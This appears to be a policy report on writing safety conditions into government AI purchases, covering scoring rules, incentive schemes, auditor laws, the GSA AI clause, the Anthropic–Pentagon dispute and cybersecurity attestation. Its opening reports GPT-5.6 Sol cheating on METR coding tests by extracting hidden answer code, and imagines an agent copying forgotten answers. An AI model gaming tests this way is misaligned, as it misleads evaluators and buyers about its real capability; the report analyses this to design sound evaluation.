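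METR's June 2026 test of the same model also shows how much a result can depend on the scoring rule. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the time people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. In some, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the test instead of solving the problem, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up, and calculated the result in three ways.

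| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tests can measure reliably |

METR considered none of these figures robust. The test measured capability, but a safety test raises the same problem. Suppose an AI claims agent finds the correct decisions in a file that the testers forgot to remove, and copies them. The agency could count those answers as correct, count them as wrong or run the test again. It should publish its rule before testing, because otherwise each bidder will argue for whichever rule suits it.

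### Paying for the part that can be measured

A sound measure can do harm when money depends on it. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Holmström and Milgrom study a worker who divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the employer pays for results on the measured tasks, the worker may neglect the others. They give the example of teachers who, when paid by test scores, spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

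With two tasks, of which only the first is measurable, the best payment for each unit of the measured result is

α = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *r*σ²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂))

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ measure how fast the cost of further effort rises on each task, and *C*₁₂ measures how much work on one task raises the cost of work on the other. *r* is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ² is the amount of random error in the measurement.

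In the benefits purchase, the measured task might be reducing errors on test claims, and the unmeasured task might be watching for faults that could stop all benefit payments. This example uses invented values of 1 for *B*₁, *C*₁₁, *C*₂₂ and *r*σ², and 0.5 for *C*₁₂ because the same engineers do both tasks. The best payment would be 0.57 if the unmeasured task were worth nothing, 0.29 if both tasks were equally valuable, and zero if the unmeasured task were worth twice as much as the measured one.

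The agency may then do better to pay a flat price, even though it can measure errors perfectly well. This result assumes that the supplier would do some unmeasured work without a reward, perhaps out of professional pride, since otherwise there would be no effort to divert from that work. The argument reverses when work on one task makes the other easier (a negative *C*₁₂), as when better records help engineers find both kinds of fault.

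### The NHS Maternity Incentive Scheme

England's National Health Service (NHS) has paid for measured safety since 2018 through the Maternity Incentive Scheme. NHS Resolution, which insures NHS hospitals against negligence claims, runs the scheme. Maternity care accounted for £2.5 billion of the £4.9 billion cost of clinical negligence in 2024/25, so even a small improvement in maternity safety could save a lot of money.

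Under the Maternity Incentive Scheme, each trust (a body that runs a group of hospitals) pays 10% on top of its maternity insurance contribution. In the scheme's first seven years, a trust that completed all ten safety actions got this money back, plus a share of what other trusts had forfeited. The actions included reviewing deaths properly, planning staffing and listening to patients. According to NHS Resolution's *A year in the Maternity Incentive Scheme 2024/25* (2025), trusts each paid between £140,000 and £3.86M into the scheme in 2024/25.

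Trusts assess themselves, and the chief executive and board must approve each declaration. The declaration is an attestation, a signed statement by an organisation that it meets a requirement. US defence contractors give similar attestations about cybersecurity.

Several of the trusts that claimed full compliance ran some of the country's most troubled maternity services. Shrewsbury and Telford Hospital NHS Trust received money for the first year, then reassessed its returns and conceded that it lacked the evidence to support full compliance, according to its *Maternity Incentive Scheme Statement* (2020). It repaid £953,000, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Hospitals forced to repay millions*. East Kent, which was at the centre of a scandal over baby deaths, repaid £2.36M, KentOnline reported. Nottingham also claimed compliance and later repaid its money. An independent review found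 years of serious and repeated failures in care there, according to Lancashire and South Cumbria ICB's *Publication of the Independent Review of Maternity Services* (2026).

BBC News' *NHS trust wrongly claimed £5m for maternity care* reports that 24 trusts had to repay money from the first four years, 18 of them more than once. Leeds received £4,887,084 after declaring full compliance two years running. The false declarations emerged only after the Care Quality Commission, the health regulator, rated Leeds's maternity care inadequate and NHS Resolution asked the trust to check its returns. Leeds repaid the full amount, then received £2.1M from a separate fund for trusts that need to improve.

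This doesn't prove that trusts lied, but the payments gave them little reason to doubt their own returns. HFMA's *Maternity safety* describes a trust that admitted it had completed only nine of the ten actions in the first year, and received about £170,000 toward the missing one. Its maternity contribution in 2019/20 was £9.6M, so a full rebate was worth roughly £0.9M. If the only sanction for a false claim is repayment, a trust in that position would expect to gain financially from overclaiming unless the chance of detection exceeded about 80%. If it could still get the £170,000 after being caught, as Leeds got its improvement money, overclaiming would pay unless detection was certain.

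NHS Resolution responded by checking some declarations against external data and re-examining others. External checks cover three of the ten actions, and no trust lost its compliant status after such a check in the sixth year. Full compliance rose from 53% of trusts in the first year to 84% in the sixth.

It is much less clear that care became safer. NHS Resolution's evaluation, published in March 2026, found no statistically significant relationship between compliance and rates of stillbirth or neonatal death. It attributes this mainly to a lack of variation, since most trusts now comply. That explanation is reasonable, but it also means that compliance no longer distinguishes good trusts from bad ones very well.

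*Seven lessons for financial incentivisation schemes in healthcare* draws on interviews with 35 people who had run the scheme or taken part in it. The money made hospital boards pay attention to maternity safety, and staff could use it to argue for resources. The effect on day-to-day care was less obvious, according to THIS Institute, the Cambridge research centre behind the study. A trust that completed nine actions forfeited the same rebate as one that completed none. Trusts close to full compliance spent disproportionate effort on small items, and some that expected to fail gave up. This diversion of effort is close to what Holmström and Milgrom's theory predicts, though interviews cannot show how much that effort would have improved safety if spent elsewhere.

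NHS Resolution has since simplified the scheme. It cut the detailed requirements from 155 in the fifth year to 84 in the sixth and 36 in the eighth, which began in April 2026. It has also reduced the ten actions to six. It is developing other checks, including reviews of one trust by another, according to its *Maternity (Perinatal) Incentive Scheme Year 8* (2026).

### Who should do the measuring

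The obvious remedy for false attestations is third-party assessment, in which a body independent of the supplier checks the same requirement. But some assessors are more independent than others. For example, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on private information. METR warns the public against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

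An assessor's findings can depend on who hires them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became more truthful and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several rules together, so its results don't show how much each one mattered.

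Three American state laws passed in 2026 deal with AI auditors, and none goes as far as the Gujarat experiment. California's SB 813 (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". These bodies must show expertise in assessing AI risks and manage their conflicts of interest. The company being assessed may pay them market rates, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. The scheme is voluntary. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit that follows one of the identified standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

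An earlier version of SB 813 would have been more useful to government buyers than the law as signed. That version covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as well as checks of legal compliance, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The signed law has no such standard. Its covered audits assess the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a buyer cannot tell from a pass which of two compliant suppliers is safer.

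California's AB 1405, summarized in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), regulates the auditors themselves. The state must create a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may conduct a covered audit without registering. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they take part in the audit, but it also forbids audits where a financial or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair independence. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) put the state's cost for an earlier version at $5M to $10M a year.

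Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the Act and whether its internal controls are adequate to ensure compliance. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to state authorities within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026). These reports could eventually improve the record of severe incidents.

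These laws would give a benefits agency only part of what it needs. Illinois auditors will examine the company that develops the underlying model, but the agency's supplier may be a smaller firm that builds a claims system on top of it. The audits will also check compliance with safety procedures, not how many benefit claims System A gets wrong. The agency has to measure that itself or pay someone else to do it. It should choose the assessor, since the Gujarat evidence suggests that one chosen by the supplier would be less reliable.

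### What an agency can defend today

For routine errors, an agency can test each bidder's system on past claims that experienced officials have already checked. The agency should keep the claims secret, mix them with ordinary work where it can do so safely, and use new ones each time. The same set can be used to test both systems. If establishing the right answer costs $20 of staff time per claim, a set of 11,700 costs about $234,000, which is modest compared with the $2.0M difference in price.

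The results support broad tiers better than exact scores. With 11,700 test claims, System A's measured error rate would usually fall between 0.29% and 0.51%, and System B's between 0.12% and 0.28%. A tier boundary near 0.3% would nearly always put both systems in the right tiers. With only 2,000 claims, the ranges would widen to 0.12% to 0.68% for System A and 0% to 0.40% for System B, and the same boundary would often misplace one of them. Using more tiers would require more tests.

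Tiers recreate some of the maternity scheme's problems, since a supplier just below a boundary has a strong reason to work on the few test items that would lift it into the next tier. Several small increases in reward would do less damage than one large increase. An agency should also require a supplier that makes a false declaration to pay back more than it gained.

An agency cannot use two systems' records to establish that one has a 2% annual risk of a severe incident and the other 1%. It can check whether each supplier has a credible safety case and whether its safeguards work in simulated failures. One tier might require proof that the system stops safely when it malfunctions. A higher tier might also require an independent assessor to show that staff can restore payments within a day. This evidence supports a judgment that one system is safer, but any numerical estimate should be published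 with a wide range.

Every result needs an expiry date, and a year is a reasonable maximum. A result should expire sooner if the supplier changes the underlying model, the tools the agent can use or its instructions. Three full retests in a year after such changes would add about $700,000, so the agency might allow a smaller test for minor changes and share the cost of testing with other agencies that use the same system. When a result expires, the system should drop to the tier that its remaining evidence supports until it passes a retest.

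## Writing safety conditions into government AI contracts

A test result protects a buyer only if the contract lets the buyer act on it. If an agency finds that its new system makes twice as many errors as the supplier promised, it needs the right to suspend the system and to pay less. The agency can get these rights most easily while suppliers are still competing for the contract. Once it has signed, it must bargain with a single supplier, which can charge for every change.

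### Conditions for each stage of a purchase

An agency makes its first safety decision when it defines what it needs, because it can then limit what the AI may do. In the invented benefits purchase, the agency could let the agent approve claims alone but require an official to review every proposed refusal. If the agent proposes 200,000 refusals a year, each review takes five minutes, and staff time costs $60 an hour, the reviews cost $1.0M a year. If all routine errors are wrongful refusals and officials catch half of them, the reviews prevent $2.0M of harm with System A and $1.0M with System B.

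Human review lowers the total of price, expected loss and review costs from $17.0M to $16.0M for A and leaves it at $15.5M for B. B is still the better purchase, but by $0.5M instead of $1.5M. The agency therefore has to decide how far it will rely on human review before it can work out what a safer system is worth. The assumption that reviewers catch half the errors may be optimistic, since busy officials may approve whatever the agent proposes. The agency can test this by including some refusals it knows are wrong among the cases officials review.

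The solicitation, the document that invites bids, should set out the entry conditions and the evidence needed to meet them. It should also require each bidder to state which underlying model its system uses, who can change that model, and which uses the supplier or the model's developer will refuse to support. The agency then learns of any conflict while it can still choose another bidder.

Before awarding the contract, the agency should test the exact version the supplier will deliver. It can then run a trial in which the agent proposes decisions but officials still make them. The trial exposes problems that a prepared test set may miss, such as badly scanned forms, without putting claimants at risk.

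The contract should then make the winning bidder's claims binding. System B's supplier won by promising an error rate of 0.2%. If the real rate is 0.4%, the extra harm is $2.0M a year, and the agency has paid an extra $2.0M for a reduction in routine errors that it did not get. The contract should state the promised rate, how the agency will measure it, and how far the price falls if the supplier misses it. It should also give the agency access to the system's records and require the supplier to report changes and failures.

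Monitoring shows whether the supplier keeps its promise. Suppose officials recheck 1,000 randomly chosen decisions a month at $20 each, which costs $240,000 a year. At B's promised error rate of 0.2%, they would expect two errors a month. If a faulty update raised the rate to 2%, they would expect 20 and would notice within a month. If the rate rose only to 0.4%, they would expect about four, which could easily be chance, and they would need about five months of samples to detect the change reliably.

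Finally, the agency needs to be able to stop using the agent. An official who decides 20 claims a day, 220 days a year, decides 4,400 a year, so replacing the agent completely would take about 227 officials. If the agency has dismissed its officials, it cannot switch off a faulty agent without stopping payments, the severe incident it wanted to avoid. It could keep enough trained staff to handle urgent claims, and require the supplier to hand over its records in a format that another system can read.

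### White House purchasing policy

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sets purchasing policy for federal agencies. In its April 2025 memorandum on buying AI (M-25-22), OMB tells agencies to avoid dependence on one supplier, favour American AI, and forbid suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent.

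The main safety provisions are in a companion memorandum, M-25-21, which governs how agencies use AI. It applies stricter rules to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A system that automatically decides benefit claims would almost certainly qualify. The agency must test a high-impact system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, and give people a way to appeal. M-25-22 requires contract terms that make this possible, since an agency would struggle to monitor a system if the supplier withheld the records.

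Memorandum M-26-04, issued in December 2025, is mainly about political neutrality. It carries out an executive order against what the administration calls "woke AI", and applies to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots and most agents. Suppliers must follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The memorandum also requires some documents that would help in assessing safety, including the supplier's acceptable use policy and a description of the model. Under the executive order, a supplier that breaks these terms and does not correct the breach must pay for its system's removal.

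### The GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts that other agencies share, spent much of 2026 writing a standard clause for AI, numbered 552.239-7001. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered every solicitation and contract for AI capabilities. It would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a system for any lawful government purpose, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026). It would also have banned AI components made or controlled by non-US entities. Industry objected strongly to the draft's breadth, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026).

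The June revision dropped the ban on foreign components. It added a cap on what a contractor must pay for decommissioning (removing the system), and gave contractors notice and a chance to correct a breach before termination, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It kept detailed rules on neutrality, including a ban on introducing partisan bias through training data or instructions. The government could also test a model unannounced, using undisclosed benchmarks (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026).

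GSA issued the current text of the clause on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October. Will (2026) explains in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA used a class deviation, which lets an agency change its purchasing policy immediately and hold formal rulemaking later. Contracting officers may add the clause to existing contracts. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA also planned to add the clause on 6 November to the Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of standing contracts with commercial suppliers.

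The clause applies only if the government is buying a system in which an LLM is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. The hypothetical claims agent would meet both tests if the agency bought it through GSA. But the clause generally excludes AI that a contractor uses only in its own back office. If the agency instead hired a contractor to process claims, and the contractor used its own AI to help, the contractor might argue that the clause did not apply. The contracting officer can prevent this by specifying that the clause applies.

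The table groups the main terms by the concern they address, based on accounts by Will, Mondaq and MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*.

| Concern | Main terms in the current clause |
|---|---|
| Safety | Commercially reasonable means for officials to oversee the model and intervene; a summary of the steps an agent records; notice of weaker safeguards within seven days; government testing; suspension at any time |
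| Data | Government ownership of its data; no training on that data without authorisation; separation from other customers' data; deletion when the contract ends; reports of security incidents within 72 hours |
| National origin | Maximum use of systems developed and run in the United States; disclosure of changes made at a foreign government's request |
| Political neutrality | Reasonable efforts to make factual answers accurate and objective; government tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content" |

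The neutrality terms are much weaker than in June, when contractors had to ensure that a model was truthful and nonpartisan. Contractors now need only make reasonable efforts toward accuracy and objectivity. The data terms are the most specific part of the clause, in keeping with its title, *Basic Safeguarding of Data*.

The seven-day notice is the most useful safety term for a buyer that relies on earlier tests. A contractor has seven days to tell the government about a material change that materially weakens safety guardrails, increases bias or makes the output less accurate. Suppose a change doubled System A's error rate from 0.4% to 0.8%, and the supplier reported it on the seventh day. By then the agent would have decided about 19,000 claims and made about 77 extra errors, costing $77,000. The agency could tolerate that loss, but not a week's delay in learning that a change had removed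 the safeguard against stopping everyone's payments. It would therefore need advance notice of changes to that safeguard.

The supplier must also recognise that a change is material. A company that builds a claims system on another firm's model may not know that the model has changed. The Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that contractors may be responsible for meeting the clause even when they do not control the underlying model. Contractors must pass the clause's duties on to subcontractors that handle government data. The chip maker Nvidia argued for this approach, saying that obligations should depend on who handles the data, not who made the model. The approach works well for privacy but less well for safety. If the supplier runs a licensed model on its own computers, the developer may never handle government data and so may have no duty under the clause to report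 a dangerous flaw.

The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses. But none of the terms in the table sets a maximum error rate or requires a supplier to pass a safety test before it wins the contract. The benefits agency would have to write those conditions itself.

The government may also suspend use of a model at any time. In June it could do so only until the contractor had dealt with performance problems. The new right is useful in severe incidents because officials can act on a warning sign before they can prove a breach. But they can also suspend a model for reasons unrelated to safety, and a supplier that fears this may raise its price.

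If the government terminates a contract for cause, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of the value of the affected order. For a one-year order of System A, the cap would be $2.5M. If removing the system and moving the work elsewhere cost $4.0M, the agency would pay $1.5M even though the supplier was at fault. Because the cap is proportional to the order's price, the supplier of a cheap system that is hard to remove pays the smallest share of the cost. Any liability cap weakens the incentive to prevent harm beyond the capped amount.

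The clause also overrides conflicting terms in a supplier's commercial agreements. AI developers often use these agreements to limit how their products are used, so a supplier cannot rely on a limit that conflicts with the clause.

### Britain, the European Union and California

The UK's Procurement Policy Note 017, published in February 2025, is mostly about transparency. It suggests questions officials can ask bidders about whether they used AI to write the bid or will use it to deliver the service. The answers alert officials to AI they might otherwise have missed, but they do not affect the bidder's score, so the note gives suppliers no financial reason to make their AI safer.

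The European Union's model contractual clauses for AI, updated in March 2025, deal with safety more directly. Public buyers can voluntarily attach them to their contracts, using a full version for high-risk systems or a lighter one for other systems. The full version follows the EU's AI Act and requires the supplier to manage risks throughout the system's life, keep logs, allow human oversight, and deliver a suitable level of accuracy and robustness. The clauses leave payment and liability to the main contract, so a buyer that adopts them must still decide what a breach will cost the supplier.

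California puts more weight on the early stages of purchasing. The *State of California GenAI Guidelines for Public Sector Procurement, Uses and Training* (2024) tell departments buying generative AI to identify the problem before choosing a tool, and to assess the risk before signing a contract. Bidders must disclose any generative AI in what they sell. The risk assessment could lead a department to reject a dangerous use, which a disclosure form or a later penalty would not do.

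For the benefits purchase, an agency could combine California's early risk assessment with the EU's duties on the supplier and GSA's rights to test and suspend. It would still have to add its own numerical limits.

### Purchases that bypass formal tenders

Safety conditions that apply only at the point of purchase are weak because a condition attached to a formal tender has no effect on a tool that a department tries for free and then keeps. In *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed employees of seven US cities and found that AI often reached departments outside the conventional purchasing process, for example through free trials or small purchases. The interviews don't establish how common this is nationally.

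A government can close this gap by attaching the conditions to the use of AI instead of its purchase. M-25-21 does so for high-impact AI in federal agencies, whether they buy the system, build it or get it for free. A city could similarly forbid any AI tool from deciding benefit claims until it has passed the city's tests.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A government can also use its buying power to remove a supplier's own safety limits. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises Anthropic's account from a later court filing. In that account, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a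 government-specific usage policy, then insisted that September on access for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop its restrictions except for bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases the following account on the appeals court's opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

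GSA released its first draft clause, which included a licence for any lawful government purpose, on the same day as the removal order. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) presents the draft as following the government's break with Anthropic. The timing does not prove that one caused the other, but both the clause and the order would have stopped a supplier from keeping its own limits on lawful government use.

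The designation went further than cancelling a contract by also barring defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. It did not ban Anthropic's products from the rest of the federal government.

The Pentagon argued that it could not depend on a model whose maker might block tasks the department considered lawful and necessary. Anthropic acknowledged that it builds restrictions into Claude, and the department feared that the company might alter the model to prevent military work. Anthropic replied that the government was punishing it for its public views on AI safety, in breach of the First Amendment. It also argued that Congress had aimed the law at hostile foreign actors, and that Hegseth had bypassed the law's requirements for notice and a chance to respond.

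Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws to designate it a supply chain risk. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled one designation unlawful. She found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it and had no articulable basis to believe the company would sabotage its model, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

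On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The act covers risks that someone might "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority took "manipulate" to mean arrange, operate or control, which requires no hostile purpose. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's noble intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They did not dispute Judge Lin's conclusions, because their reading of the law did not require a bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor's honest and open enforcement of its restrictions was not the kind of risk that the law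 covers.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing on 13 October. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse's reason was that the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three reversals are weak evidence for this forecast without a count of the rehearing requests that the court refused.

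The Pentagon's concern is partly valid. A military unit that plans around an AI system needs to know in advance what the system will refuse to do, and may be unable to replace it during an operation. But Anthropic had stated its two limits openly, and the Pentagon could have met that concern by buying a different model. The wider ban makes a safety limit more expensive for any Pentagon supplier, because it risks losing business from defence contractors as well as its own contract. If the majority's reading stands, any developer that builds refusals into its models may face the same risk, whatever its reasons.

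The current GSA clause requires suppliers to report when they weaken safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, while the Pentagon treated two such constraints as a security risk. A buyer can consistently both want safeguards against errors and reject limits on its own choices. But suppliers need to know beforehand which limits the government will value and which it will penalise. A solicitation could list the limits the agency accepts and state that a supplier that imposes other limits will lose only that contract. Developers could then keep a safety limit without risking exclusion from other work.

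## What security conditions achieved in cybersecurity purchasing

Governments have set security conditions for software suppliers and other contractors for more than a decade, mainly to protect official data from hackers. The results are the closest available evidence of how entry conditions for AI might work. They show what it costs suppliers to comply, how often officials can rely on a supplier's word, and how easily a later government can drop a condition.

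### Defence contractors that checked themselves

The US Department of Defense buys from about 200,000 companies, many of which keep sensitive documents such as engineering drawings on their own computers. Officials call much of this material controlled unclassified information (CUI), which means that the law or government policy restricts its handling even though it is not secret. Since 2016 the department has told firms that hold CUI to meet 110 security requirements, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress. For years the department largely relied on contractors' own statements that they complied.

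In 2019 the Department of Defense's inspector general examined whether contractors were protecting controlled unclassified information on their own networks. NDIA's *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019) says the auditors selected 26 contractors but could evaluate only nine. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) found basic failings among the nine, including weak passwords, unfixed known flaws, and a lack of multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login).

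Nine firms are too small a sample to estimate how many of the 200,000 had similar problems. But the audit also found that the military services and defence agencies had no process for verifying contractors' security, Inside Defense reported. A contractor that ignored the requirements therefore ran little risk of losing business to one that paid to meet them.

The department began to close this gap in 2020, when a new rule required contracting officers to verify compliance. But the rule covered only contracts that the department awarded or extended after 30 November 2020, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022).

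### The rise and suspension of CMMC

The department established the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to replace much of this trust with third-party assessment. The program was mainly meant to confirm that contractors met existing security requirements, and it added few new ones. After complaints about cost, the department cut the original five levels to three.

| CMMC level | What the contractor holds | Requirements | Who checks |
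|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Routine contract information that is not for public release | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | An accredited private assessor if the CUI is defence-related, otherwise the contractor; every three years |
| 3 | CUI for critical programmes | 134 | A government assessment centre, every three years |

Contractors began the required self-assessments on 10 November 2025. The second phase, third-party assessment at Level 2, was due to start on 10 November 2026, with full implementation in 2028. The department suspended the second phase on 13 July 2026, but the 110 requirements still apply. National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2* explains that officials may now ask only for self-assessments, and must remove third-party requirements from open bids and existing contracts.

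Cost was the main reason the US Defense Department suspended Phase 2 of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* quotes the department's claim that compliance was forcing innovative companies out of defence work. The Small Business Administration estimates that each certification costs up to about $593,800 with an outside assessor and $388,600 without one, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). If a certificate lasts three years, the higher figure is about $198,000 a year. That is roughly 10% of annual defence sales for a firm that sells $2M, but 1% for a firm that sells $20M.

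The SBA's figures also suggest that outside assessment accounts for about a third of the cost. After the suspension, a firm that meets all 110 requirements would still pay the other two-thirds. If self-assessment saves a firm much more than a third, the firm may have stopped meeting some of the requirements. The department's estimates for an assessment were lower, from $4,042 to $117,768 depending on the type.

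There were also too few assessors, which was one of the reasons officials gave for the suspension, according to SecurityWeek. GAO counted 92 authorised assessment firms in December 2025 and criticised the department for having no documented plan in case that proved too few. If 30,000 contractors (an invented number) each needed a certificate every three years, each firm would have to complete about 109 assessments a year. The department had planned to rely on waivers if problems arose, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could defeat the programme's purpose.

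The department then asked for public comments and received more than 1,100, over half of which supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Firms facing high costs had the most reason to write, so the responses do not show what most contractors think. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, replied that self-assessment had already failed. It stands to gain from outside assessment, but the 2019 audit gives its argument some support.

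The pause was still in force on 18 November 2026, when small contractors testified to a House subcommittee. Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company, said it had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for a Level 2 assessment, pay the assessor and fix any problems. According to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, Lattie wanted the department to mark CUI more precisely, without weakening security, so that fewer firms would need the full set of protections. He said the department's reform task force had reached the same conclusion.

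The suspension came before third-party assessment was widespread, so CMMC provides no evidence on whether such assessment reduces successful attacks. It does show that a long transition can weaken an entry condition. Firms that paid early for certification lost the advantage they expected over firms that waited, and suppliers may take the next deadline less seriously. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a survey by Redspin, a contractor that sells CMMC assessments, in which most respondents were still pursuing Level 2 certification or already had it. But contractors that answer an assessor's survey are probably more committed to certification than most.

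### The software attestation

The White House tried a cheaper approach for commercial software. In 2020, hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software and used it to enter several federal agencies. The agencies had installed the update because they trusted the supplier. An executive order in May 2021 called for suppliers to write and distribute software more securely.

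In September 2022 the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies to have software producers attest that they followed specified secure development practices. A standard form followed in March 2024. If a producer could not attest, the agency had to ask OMB for an extension to keep using the product, as Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) explains.

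OMB withdrew the requirement on 23 January 2026, less than two years after releasing the form. OMB's director, Russell Vought, called the process "unproven and burdensome" in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), and said that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security and ignored insecure hardware. Agencies may still use the form. They must keep an inventory of their software and hardware and set their own policies for checking them.

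Steve Lipner, who heads the software security industry group SAFECode, disputes the claim about burden. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, he says any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the underlying standard anyway. His group's main complaint was that the form covered only some of that standard. Both accounts may be right about different firms, because the form would add little work for those with mature programmes and much more for the rest.

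OMB had better grounds for calling the process unproven, because the government had not shown that producers who signed the form sold safer software than those who did not. But OMB offered no evidence that separate agency policies would work better, and Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) predicts that they will create more uncertainty for suppliers. If 20 agencies each write a different questionnaire, a producer selling the same product to all of them must complete 20 questionnaires.

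### FedRAMP and the value of a shared assessment

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) has avoided some of that duplication for cloud services since 2011 by letting agencies reuse a single security assessment. In the traditional process, the provider hires an accredited assessor to test the service against a list of controls. An agency reviews the evidence and authorises the service, and other agencies can rely on the same evidence in their own decisions. A service that handles moderately sensitive data must meet more than 300 controls.

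Providers long complained that authorisation was expensive and often took more than a year. In a January 2024 audit, GAO found that cost estimates ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions, partly because agencies and providers counted costs differently. It also found that 24 major agencies had increased their use of FedRAMP authorisations by about 60% between July 2019 and April 2023. Sharing authorisations seems to have become more useful as agencies bought more cloud services, but the increase in use does not show that the services became more secure.

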